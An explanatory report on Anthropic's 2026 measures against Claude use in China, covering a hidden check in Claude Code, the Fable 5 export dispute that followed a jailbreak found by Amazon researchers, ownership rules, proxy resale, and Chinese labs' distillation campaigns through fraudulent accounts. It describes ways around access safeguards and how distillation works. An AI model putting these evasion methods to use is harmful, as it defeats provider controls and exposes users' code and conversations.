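# Anthropic's 2026 crackdown on the use of Claude in China

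## What Anthropic did in July 2026 and what led to it

Anthropic, an American artificial intelligence company, makes a family of AI models called Claude. It does not allow people or companies in mainland China to use them, but many do so anyway. Within about a week around the start of July 2026, this ban and the company's uneasy relations with the US government were both in the news. An Anthropic engineer admitted that Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, contained a hidden check for users with links to China. The government lifted an order that had kept Anthropic's newest general-access model, Fable 5, out of use since 12 June. Anthropic proposed joint safety standards with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic was closing the remaining ways for large Chinese companies to access Claude.

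Only the Financial Times report concerned new pressure on users in China, and the ban behind it was old. Gizmodo's *The AI Cold War Just Got Chillier* nonetheless treated most of these events as one policy, a crackdown on Chinese users paired with cooperation at home. The hidden check dated from March, and by July Anthropic was removing it. The joint standards came out of a dispute with Washington over a jailbreak, a prompt or method that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Researchers at Amazon had found one for Fable 5, and the government responded with export controls against all foreign nationals, not only Chinese ones. Relations between Anthropic and the government had already broken down earlier in the year, as DW recounts, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

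The evidence is strongest for the hidden check. Two developers reverse-engineered Claude Code and published their findings, Thereallo in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (2026) and Schmalbach in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* (2026). Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, then confirmed the check in a post on X, quoted by Gizmodo, calling it "an experiment we launched in March" against unauthorised resellers and the copying of Claude. It is less clear what Anthropic did with the signal. Schmalbach captured no live traffic, and Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) reports that a week later the company had still not published a detailed post-mortem.

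Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is the main source on the suspension and return of Fable 5. Anthropic was a party to the dispute, so its dates are more reliable than its conclusion that the Amazon finding revealed no capability that weaker models lacked.

The Financial Times relied on unnamed people. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, a brief on the report, attributes the claims about the payments company Ant to "people familiar with the matter" and those about TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to five ByteDance employees. Five employees are decent sourcing for claims about an expenses policy, but the sourcing for the claims about Ant is vaguer. In its reply, as quoted in The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026), Anthropic restates the ban and mentions "continuous, evolving detection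 systems" but neither confirms nor denies the allegations about either company.

### Anthropic's products and their appeal in China

Former executives of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. The company is based in San Francisco and by September 2025 claimed more than 300,000 business customers, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. Anthropic released Claude to selected partners in March 2023 and to the public that July, at first only in the United States and Britain. It later made Claude available in other countries but never in mainland China, according to 袁 (2026) in *Claude封号简史*, a short history of Claude bans. Anthropic calls China an unsupported region, meaning a country or territory where it does not allow the use of its services.

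Most people use Claude in a chat window. Software sends requests to it through an interface called the API. Businesses can also get Anthropic's models through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so Anthropic does not always deal with the customer directly.

Claude Code runs on the user's computer, where it can read files, run commands and edit code. It sends its requests to Claude, but a setting lets the user direct them to another address, such as an employer's internal gateway. Customers of proxy services known in China as transfer stations use the same setting. These services buy access to Claude elsewhere and resell it to people in unsupported regions. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* examines the economy that has grown up around them.

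Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the models at the centre of the June dispute, are versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 is the general-access version and has extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are separate models that check requests and replies and block those that look dangerous.

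The demand for Claude in China needs explaining because China has capable models of its own. Several of the best are open-weight, meaning anyone may download and run the trained parameters. Z.ai, one of the labs that makes them, profited from Anthropic's troubles. Its shares rose by more than 30% in Hong Kong trading when it released GLM-5.2 in June, days after Fable 5 became unavailable, Fortune (2026) reported. The company wrote on social media that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people."

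Programmers in China nonetheless go to considerable trouble to use Claude. For its June 2026 article *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, WIRED spoke to academics and to engineers at several Chinese technology companies, who said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for generating code. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has researched the resale market, told the magazine that Chinese models were "six to nine months behind" American ones and that the gap was obvious in coding. This evidence comes from interviews and one researcher's estimate, not a survey, but a case described by The Information is consistent with it. A startup co-founder in Beijing who lost Claude Code in April replaced it with another American product, OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI also bars customers in China, but at that point it did not ask for identity documents.

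American models do not lead on every task. When Anthropic repeated the tests in the Amazon report, Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, found the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's new models were ahead on broader measures. *Behold Mythos!*, an account of their launch, reports that they topped coding evaluations and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks.

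Anthropic explained why it bars Chinese companies from using Claude in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). It argued that companies controlled by authoritarian states can face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, so Claude could end up serving a hostile military. It also feared distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers commonly use distillation on their own models, but the dispute is over distillation without the consent of the company whose model supplies the outputs. Anthropic calls this "illicit" and US officials call it "adversarial", though "unauthorised" is a plainer word.

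### Timeline

- 4 September 2025: Anthropic bars companies more than 50% owned from unsupported regions, wherever they operate.
- February 2026: in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, the company describes three campaigns to copy Claude, which it attributes to the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.
- March 2026: Anthropic starts the hidden check in Claude Code, by Shihipar's account.
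- April 2026: Anthropic begins asking some users for a government photo ID and a selfie.
- 9 June 2026: Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- 12 June 2026: the US government puts both models under export controls, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone because it cannot check nationality in real time.
- June 2026: Anthropic accuses operators with links to Alibaba of copying Claude through about 25,000 fake accounts.
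- 26 June 2026: the US government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations.
- 30 June 2026: Thereallo's analysis appears, Shihipar admits to the hidden check, the government lifts the export controls, and Anthropic proposes the joint standards.
- 1 July 2026: Fable 5 returns. The removal of the hidden check is due in a Claude Code release the same day, according to Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did*.
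- 2 July 2026: the Financial Times reports that Anthropic is closing the routes Chinese companies use.
- By 7 July 2026: Alibaba has banned Claude Code, Malwarebytes reports.
- 8 July 2026: a new privacy policy puts the identity checks on a formal footing, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*.
- September 2026: Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes a case of illicit distillation that involved Fable or Mythos-class models.
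- Late October 2026: users who had proved their identity with Russian documents complain of bans, as Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) relates.
- 12 November 2026: an updated policy on location and ownership takes effect, amid reports of new identity checks and of closed accounts among holders of Chinese passports.
- 26 November 2026: sellers in China are looking for real people to stand in as account holders, reports Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*.

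Other sources give different dates for several of these events. Many outlets carried the Financial Times story on Friday 3 July, but *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026), a summary that Investing.com posted early that day, dates the original to Thursday (2 July).

Sources also differ on when Fable 5 returned. Gizmodo wrote that it "arrived Tuesday", which was 30 June, the day the export controls ended. But Anthropic said that day that it would begin restoring access "tomorrow", according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Anthropic added a note on Wednesday 1 July that access was back, so 1 July is the better date.

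The ownership rule is sometimes dated 5 September 2025 because Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) has a timestamp of 5:06 a.m. UTC, when it was still the evening of 4 September in California.

Anthropic was looking for those reselling or copying Claude in China well before the US export order of 12 June cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5. Malwarebytes suggested that the order may have prompted the hidden check, but Shihipar dated the check to March, which rules that out. The version numbers support him, since Schmalbach found the check in version 2.1.91 of Claude Code and the current version at the end of June was 2.1.196.

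### Labs, large companies and individual users

News reports about the crackdown use "Chinese" for people in different positions. Some work at AI labs that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude. Others are engineers who use Claude at work for large companies. The rest are individuals: programmers, researchers, founders of small startups and people who are just curious.

The labs are competitors. According to 袁, the February accusations involved about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a request to the model and its reply. Anthropic counted 29 million exchanges by the operators it tied to Alibaba in June. These figures come from Anthropic's own investigations. The company looks at behaviour to identify labs, and said the prompts in the February campaigns differed from ordinary use in volume, structure and focus. A change in the terms of service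 would do little to deter a lab that already works through fake accounts.

The reports about Ant and ByteDance, by contrast, describe staff who use Claude as a tool. These arrangements break Anthropic's terms but no American or Chinese law, according to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports*. The ownership rule applies directly to a company like Ant, which reportedly gave employees corporate accounts through its Singapore entity. It is less effective against ByteDance, whose engineers reportedly buy personal subscriptions, claim the cost back, and connect through virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location. Anthropic could identify such an engineer only by checking the person or the connection, because the account looks like any other private customer's.

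Checks of that sort mainly affect individuals, who buy accounts on the shopping site Taobao or through Telegram, or use a transfer station, and can lose access without warning. 袁 describes a man who for a long time dared to write to Claude only in English, and who lost his account after more than a year because the system misidentified him as a minor. The November rules depend on a user's location and a company's ownership, not on nationality, but users reported inconsistent outcomes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes one customer who passed a review on 31 October and lost the account after a second review on 12 November, while others with Chinese passports kept their access. These reports come from users themselves, and Anthropic had published no total for the checks or the closures.

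The groups overlap, which makes precise enforcement hard. Alibaba is accused of copying Claude, but it is also an employer that has told its own staff to stop using Claude Code. The February campaigns ran through proxy services, and so does much of the access that ordinary programmers buy, so a measure against proxies affects both. The hidden check had the same problem, because its lists included the names of AI labs, the web domains of companies such as ByteDance and Ant, and the addresses of resellers. Thereallo pointed out that any serious adversary could defeat the check by changing a hostname or a time zone, and that it would mostly catch "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things".

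## Who is barred from Claude, and how Chinese companies still reached it

Anthropic publishes a list of the places where people may use Claude rather than a list of banned countries. Everywhere else is an unsupported region. China and Russia are not on the list, according to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), and neither are Iran and North Korea, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

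Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make its Supported Regions Policy part of the contract and require business customers and their users to follow it. A company in Singapore that opens an account is therefore also responsible for any staff who log in from Shanghai.

A separate document, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), sets out what people may do with Claude. It applies to direct customers and to those who get Claude through a cloud provider or an authorised reseller. If Anthropic suspects a breach, it may warn the user, slow or limit the account, or close it.

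The Usage Policy concerns how people use Claude and does not categorically exclude any industry. The regional policy depends on who the customer is and where they are, so a Chinese-owned firm would break it even if it used Claude only to translate hotel menus.

### Location, ownership and control

Until September 2025 the restriction depended mainly on location, so Chinese companies could sign up through a subsidiary incorporated in a supported country. Anthropic acknowledged that some were doing so. It responded by barring any organisation, wherever it operates, whose owners put it under "control from jurisdictions where our products are not permitted". This includes any entity "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". The change took effect immediately, according to *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* (Hughes,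 2025), a short item on the Financial Times's report of the decision.

The rule bars companies controlled by someone in an unsupported region. A stake above 50% is the clearest example of control, but not the only one. This distinction starts to matter when there is more than one layer of ownership.

Suppose a company in Shanghai owns 60% of a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which owns 70% of a software firm in Singapore. One way to measure the Shanghai company's indirect stake in the Singapore firm is to multiply the two percentages, which gives 42%, less than a majority. The other way is to look at who controls the votes. The Shanghai company has a majority in the holding company, so it decides how the holding company votes its 70%, and by this measure the Singapore firm has a Chinese majority owner.

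Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how to count indirect stakes, so it is unclear which percentage is right. But the Singapore firm may not use Claude even if its indirect Chinese ownership is only 42%, because the Shanghai company can choose the holding company's board and, through it, the Singapore firm's board. That is control from China in any ordinary sense of the word. (The US Treasury follows the chain in a similar way when it applies sanctions to the subsidiaries of blocked companies.) If the holding company had its headquarters in Shenzhen, no multiplication would be needed, because a company headquartered in China would own 70% of the Singapore firm directly.

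Other structures are harder to judge. If three unrelated Chinese companies each hold 20% of a firm, they own 60% of it together, but none of them controls it. Anthropic's use of the plural "companies" suggests that it would add the stakes together. A Chinese shareholder with 45% may well control a firm if the other shares are scattered among hundreds of small investors. The firm would then fail the control test despite being under the 50% line. Outsiders would struggle to identify such a firm, because control depends on voting rights and board seats that private companies often don't disclose.

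### What changed in November 2026

The regional rule changed very little. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, announced revised policies effective 12 November and described most of the revisions as clarifications. Many are unrelated to China and cover subjects such as networks of fake accounts, election interference, guidance software for weapons, and cruelty towards Anthropic's own models.

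According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), the clarified policy excludes entities that are registered or headquartered in an unsupported region, or that are majority-owned or controlled by people or organisations there. Meduza compared the November list of countries with the 12 May version and found them identical.

Russian media still reported a new ban on the eve of the change. The business daily Kommersant headlined its story *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) ("Anthropic has tightened the rules on access to Claude for companies from Russia"), but the article noted that Anthropic's documents describe a clarification of existing rules. Kommersant said the restriction covers the Claude website, Claude Code, the API, and models that customers get through cloud platforms and resellers. The Decoder's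 *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* had already reported in 2025 that the ownership rule applied to organisations using Claude through cloud services.

The wording differs from the 2025 announcement in one respect. Anthropic's example then mentioned only companies as owners, while the current policy also covers people. If a founder who lives in Beijing personally owns 80% of a startup in Singapore, the startup is now clearly excluded. Under the 2025 wording, that result depended on the general test of control. Anthropic may have made this change well before November, since Meduza found no changes to the page since May.

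It is less clear whether the restriction covers founders who have left China. EconoTimes refers to owners "there", in the unsupported region, while Meduza refers to owners "from" unsupported regions, which could include emigrants. The 2025 announcement refers to control from certain jurisdictions, which fits EconoTimes's wording better. On that reading, a Chinese citizen who lives in Singapore and owns a company there is allowed to use Claude. But The Information's headline, *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, suggests that such founders still had reason to worry.

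Meduza reads the rule as excluding people who work for a company registered in an unsupported region, even when they are somewhere else. On that reading, an engineer posted to London by a company registered in Beijing may not use Claude, but a Chinese citizen who works in London for a British company may use it.

Kommersant also wrote that Anthropic attributed the tightening to its planned stock market listing and the need to eliminate revenue from customers who break the regional policy. Meduza and EconoTimes covered the same update but don't mention this, so the claim rests on one newspaper's account. It is still plausible, because a company about to sell shares has good reason to find out how much of its revenue comes from customers it claims not to serve.

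*The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its filing for the listing, warns investors that future US orders or laws could restrict it from serving customers with links to China and require it to add technical access controls. Anthropic also warns that Beijing could retaliate by limiting access to American models.

### Why Anthropic excludes Chinese-owned companies

The security argument for the ban is that Chinese companies may have to share data or help intelligence services, which is also a reason to look at who owns a company. Anthropic wrote that such companies would find this pressure hard to resist wherever they operate and whatever their employees prefer. If so, an office in Singapore offers little protection, because the authorities can pressure the parent company, which can instruct the subsidiary.

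Anthropic also gave a more commercial reason in the announcement. It feared that Chinese companies would use Claude to improve their own AI and then compete with "trusted technology companies headquartered in the United States and allied countries". Anthropic is itself such a company, so it has reason to restrict access both to preserve the American lead in AI and to keep its own customers. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive counts.

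An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would reduce revenue by an amount in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", a remark Dawn also carried. Hughes reported that Anthropic understood some of this business would go to rivals. The company's estimate cannot be checked, but a firm that only wanted to look tough on China could have found a cheaper way. If the figure is roughly right, Chinese-owned groups were already a sizeable market for Claude, or were about to become one.

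Before the ownership rule existed, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly advocated technological sanctions against China, particularly after the Chinese startup DeepSeek surprised Silicon Valley with an advanced model in early 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. The September announcement repeats the company's call for strong export controls to keep authoritarian states from developing the most advanced AI, and the ownership rule applies roughly the same policy to Anthropic's own sales.

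One objection to the rule is that ownership is a poor proxy for risk. A design studio in Singapore with a Chinese majority shareholder, no office in China and no interest in AI research poses little danger, but it is banned just as a subsidiary of a Chinese AI lab is. The rule could also allow companies that may pose more danger, such as an American-owned firm with a large engineering centre in a supported country and a 49% Chinese shareholder, who may have considerable influence.

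Anthropic would probably answer that it has millions of exchanges to deal with and cannot investigate each customer's intentions, whereas a company's ownership is a fact and often on public record. The legal argument also concerns what a government could force a company to do later, so a customer's harmless record so far would not address that risk. This is a reasonable defence of the rule as a filter for companies that sign up under their own names, but a weaker one of the rule as protection against distillation, because the labs Anthropic accuses did not sign up under theirs.

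### What the Financial Times found

The Financial Times report of July 2026 showed that much of the ban had no effect in practice. It described several ways Chinese companies reached Claude. The rule covers some of them better than others, and Anthropic would need different information to block them.

Ant, the payments company, gave employees corporate Claude accounts that they reached through its intranet, which connected to an Ant entity in Singapore, according to OODA Loop's summary of Financial Times reporting. The newspaper cited people familiar with the matter. The ownership rule was written to stop exactly this arrangement, but Anthropic was still closing such routes ten months after announcing the rule.

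Chinese ownership is hard to detect partly because a corporate account opened by a Singapore company looks like any other Singapore account. If staff in China connect through the company's own network, their requests may appear to come from the Singapore office. Anthropic has to trace who owns the customer, including through any parent companies. This should be quick for a company as prominent as Ant, but it can take a lot of work for an unknown firm behind two or three holding companies, and Anthropic has hundreds of thousands of business customers.

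ByteDance's engineers used Claude through their own accounts, and the company did not supply the connection. OODA Loop wrote that ByteDance "does not facilitate access to Claude", but five employees told the Financial Times that it began reimbursing personal subscriptions in 2026. The company presumably knew that these subscriptions were for Claude.

The rule bars these engineers on two grounds, their location and their employer, but neither is visible in a private customer's account. Blocking the VPNs the engineers use would also block people in supported countries who use them for privacy or because their employer requires it.

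A third route led through cloud providers. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* lists Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, among the services that Chinese companies used. The report again relies on people familiar with the matter, and the published summaries do not show how much access any one company bought this way. The ban applies to cloud customers, but Azure customers sign contracts with Microsoft and pay Microsoft, so Anthropic depends on Microsoft to identify them and enforce the ban. A cloud provider also sells these companies other services, such as storage and databases, and may have no reason of its own to turn them away.

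The Financial Times also described services that outside firms set up to pass on access to Claude, according to Carlini in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. Providing this access is itself a business.

Anthropic said it was expanding its detection systems and closing accounts that broke the rules anywhere in the world, The Free Press Journal reported. These measures would help against VPNs and resale, which leave traces in how an account behaves. They would do less about a corporate account in Singapore that breaks the rules because of who owns the company, since the account's behaviour may be ordinary.

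When Alibaba banned Claude Code that month, it also told employees to delete all Claude models, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem*, which cites The Information. The order suggests that some employees had been using Claude, which is indirect evidence of its use at large Chinese companies.

### The resale trade

Most people in China who want Claude don't work for a company with a Singapore office, but they can use the transfer stations instead. WIRED's June 2026 report, *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, found that startups, researchers and enthusiasts had developed increasingly sophisticated workarounds over the previous year and that Anthropic's safeguards had often failed to stop them.

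Customers of a transfer station pay its operator and send their requests to the operator's server, which returns Claude's answers. They don't need a foreign address or an Anthropic account. The operator earns the difference between what it charges and what it pays, and its main risk is that Anthropic will close its accounts.

Price seems to be part of the attraction, since ChinaTalk called its article on this economy *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*. (Tokens are the small units of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use.) Middlemen may be able to charge less than Anthropic's metered price by spreading subscriptions over many customers, because a subscription costs the same each month however much of the allowance is used.

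The operator can read everything that passes through its server, including a company's source code, and can keep the exchanges and sell them to an AI lab as training data. It could also answer some requests with a cheaper model, and a programmer who asks for a short script may never notice. A student may accept these risks, but they help to explain why a large company would sooner reimburse personal subscriptions or use its own foreign subsidiary.

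Resale is difficult to stop because it resembles legitimate business. Thousands of software companies build products on Claude, and they also send many people's requests through a single account. To Anthropic, an app for lawyers in Chicago and a transfer station may both look like one busy customer with varied traffic. When Anthropic identifies a station and closes its account, the operator can move its customers to another account, and they may notice only a short interruption. A station that lost accounts faster than it could replace them would have to raise its prices, so enforcement can make resale more expensive even where it cannot end it.

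As one response, Anthropic may ask users for identity documents after it detects unauthorised resale or access from an unsupported region, according to EconoTimes. The account holder who has to provide them may be a reseller, a reseller's customer, or someone who was travelling.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT or its other products in China either, as Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes. Anthropic's ownership rule went further. A lawyer told the news agency AFP in September 2025 that it was the first formal ban of its kind by a major US AI company, which implies that neither OpenAI nor Google had one at the time. Dawn reports that the lawyer also said people were bound to ask whether other companies would, or should, do the same.

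On 21 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would review third-party platforms that connect users directly to its models, and that these platforms would need its approval from 20 November. They include model routers, which let a customer use many companies' models through one service. Operators must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations, EconoTimes reported.

OpenAI's measure applies to intermediaries, while Anthropic's ownership rule applies to the final customer. Requiring approval gives a legitimate router a reason to know its users, because it could otherwise lose access to the models. The requirement has less effect on a transfer station, which never asks for approval and can present itself as an ordinary customer. The ownership rule is similarly weak against companies that hide who owns them. But if a Chinese group signs up openly through a Singapore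 subsidiary, Anthropic's published rule excludes the subsidiary because of its parent, while OpenAI's published measure, a review of intermediaries, does not address ownership.

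## Distillation: how it works and what Chinese labs are accused of taking

A ban can stop a company from using Claude in future, but an AI lab can keep training its own models on the replies it has already saved. Anthropic accused Chinese labs of this on three occasions in 2026, citing larger numbers each time. Those numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what a lab can learn from another company's model when it receives only text.

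### From saved replies to a trained model

Suppose a lab wants its model to get better at fixing software bugs. It collects prompts, perhaps 100,000 descriptions of broken programs, sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the replies. It discards the bad replies, for instance by running each repaired program to see whether it still fails. Finally, it trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the remaining replies.

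A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, the student receives the prompt and the beginning of the teacher's reply, and has to predict the next token. For a prompt x and a reply made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training loss is

L_text = − Σₜ log p_S(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here p_S is the probability that the student gives to each token the teacher wrote, and the sum runs over the whole reply. A token the student gave a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the loss, while one it gave a 90% chance adds 0.11. The lab adjusts the student's parameters to lower the total, which makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning, and they also do it with answers written by people.

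Distillation originally meant something more demanding, in which the student learns to match all the probabilities the teacher assigned:

L_match = − Σₜ Σᵥ p_T(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) · log p_S(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p_T is the teacher's probability for that token. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a 60% chance of coming next, "therefore" 30% and "hence" 10%, and then writes "so". A student trained on the text alone learns only that "so" was right. Matching the probabilities teaches it far more per token, because it also learns that "therefore" was a good alternative and that thousands of other words were not.

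A company that owns both models can use this method. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) tested mixtures of the matching loss and the ordinary loss on training text. Larger and better-trained teachers generally helped more, but with the right mixture even a weaker teacher could improve a stronger student.

Anthropic's customers cannot do this because the API returns text without the full table of probabilities. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, makes this point in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* and suggests that "synthetic data" is a better name for what the Chinese labs collect. A lab could estimate some of the probabilities by sending the same prompt thousands of times, but each attempt would cost money and attract attention.

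### Reasoning and grading

The final answer to a hard problem is often short. If the answer is 17, the student model has only that number to learn from, and the number doesn't show how the teacher model reached it. A reasoning trace, the text a model produces before its answer, may run to thousands of tokens and include the steps, checks and abandoned attempts. The student can be trained to predict each of those tokens.

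*The Distillation Game* (2026) illustrates the difference with tests on a student model, Llama-3.2-3B, which is small and open-weight. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the student scored under 1% before training, 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone, and 53.6% after training on traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Traces from GPT and Gemini models produced similar results. The gains were much smaller on MATH, a harder test, where the student scored 11.3% with question-and-answer training and 16.3% with Claude's traces. A student that starts near zero on school maths probably gains a good deal just from learning how to set out a solution, so the GSM8K result may overstate how much mathematics it learned.

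The kind of teacher model can matter more than its size on some tasks. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) reports on very small models trained to summarise and classify articles. The student of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 75.1 on summaries, while the student of a 120-billion-parameter model scored 71.0, but the larger teacher's student was better at classification.

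Anthropic shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original, partly to make copying harder. *The Distillation Game* found that a student model learned less from summaries than from full reasoning traces, though it still learned something. Anthropic says several labs found ways to recover reasoning it had meant to hide.

A strong model can also grade another model's work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, receives a score for each attempt, and is adjusted so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. A simple program can score arithmetic, but only a very capable model can judge some harder tasks. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of translating an entire codebase into another programming language with every feature intact. A lab that uses Claude as the grader trains its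 student model on Claude's judgement, possibly without using any answers that Claude wrote. Labs can also use a strong model to clean up their existing training data.

### The February, June and September accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for roughly four-fifths of the exchanges. It wanted Claude's skill at agentic coding, in which a model uses tools to carry out a programming task over many steps. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Moonshot's interests were broader and included data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer.

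DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller. The company collected Claude's reasoning, used Claude as a grader, and had it write censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks this last task was meant to teach DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter dated 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The operators were allegedly targeting Claude's software engineering and agentic reasoning capabilities, and this was the first time Anthropic had accused a major Chinese conglomerate, according to The Next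 Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

Anthropic also used the letter to lobby the senators. It complained that such campaigns turn American research spending into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors" (quoted in Uren 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). It asked for penalties and reminded the senators that Alibaba has a New York stock listing.

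In September, Anthropic attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs and gave figures for five of them. The daily rates below are simple averages over the periods it gave.

| Disclosure | Company | Period counted | Exchanges (more than) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | not stated | 150,000 | – |
| February | Moonshot | not stated | 3.4 million | – |
| February | MiniMax | not stated | 13 million | – |
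| June | Alibaba | 22 April–5 June (45 days) | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May–July (92 days) | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| September | Moonshot | May–July (92 days) | 23 million | 250,000 |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

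Moonshot's September total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek sent more than three times as many requests a day during the two weeks Anthropic counted. At that rate, DeepSeek would have matched its February total in just over four hours.

SenseTime and MiniMax have no totals for September because they also got Claude's replies by other means. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which got them from apps and routing services that logged their users' conversations. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that the service is meant to collect users' conversations. A lab that buys transcripts needs no Claude account, so counts of exchanges by account will miss some of what the labs obtained.

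The exchange counts will also include uses that are not strictly distillation. Over ten days in June, Zhipu used most of its traffic, more than 3 million exchanges, to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and to research model architectures, though Anthropic did not say how much of the 151 million this accounts for.

### Alibaba's two totals

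Anthropic did not explain why its count rose from 28.8 million exchanges in June to 151 million in September. Both counts cover 1 May to 5 June. If the June count was complete, at least 122 million of the later total came between 6 June and 31 July, or about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. That rate is possible, since Anthropic says the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million a day.

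Anthropic may also have missed some of the spring traffic at first. It found that Alibaba relied on two main pools of accounts and quickly switched to the second when Anthropic banned the first. If investigators linked the second pool to Alibaba only after the June letter, they would have added exchanges from weeks they had already counted. The account numbers don't show whether this happened. The letter mentioned almost 25,000 accounts, while the September figures include nearly 5,000 for the first pool but no count for the second.

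On either explanation, the July figures suggest that the crackdown was not working well at first. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges all took place that month, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was closing the remaining routes. The totals for Alibaba and Moonshot also run to the end of July, but there are no monthly figures to show whether their traffic was rising or falling by then. Anthropic could evidently recognise much of this traffic, at least in hindsight, but could not yet prevent it.

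The measures the newspaper described mostly covered corporate accounts and personal subscriptions, which the labs hardly needed. Changes to the models may have done more to limit distillation, since Anthropic reported that what distillers could collect had fallen steeply by October.

### Customers who got Claude without knowing it

According to the September report, some people who thought they were using a Chinese model were getting replies from Claude. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It presented Claude's replies as coming from its own model, Kimi, and saved at least some of them for training.

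DeepSeek was more selective, checking incoming requests for signs of particular coding tools, including Claude Code, and relaying some of those users' requests to Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's larger models. A programmer who had set up Claude Code to use a DeepSeek model could therefore have received answers from Claude instead.

A lab has good reasons to do this. Working programmers send more varied and realistic requests than it could invent, and the customers get good answers in the meantime.

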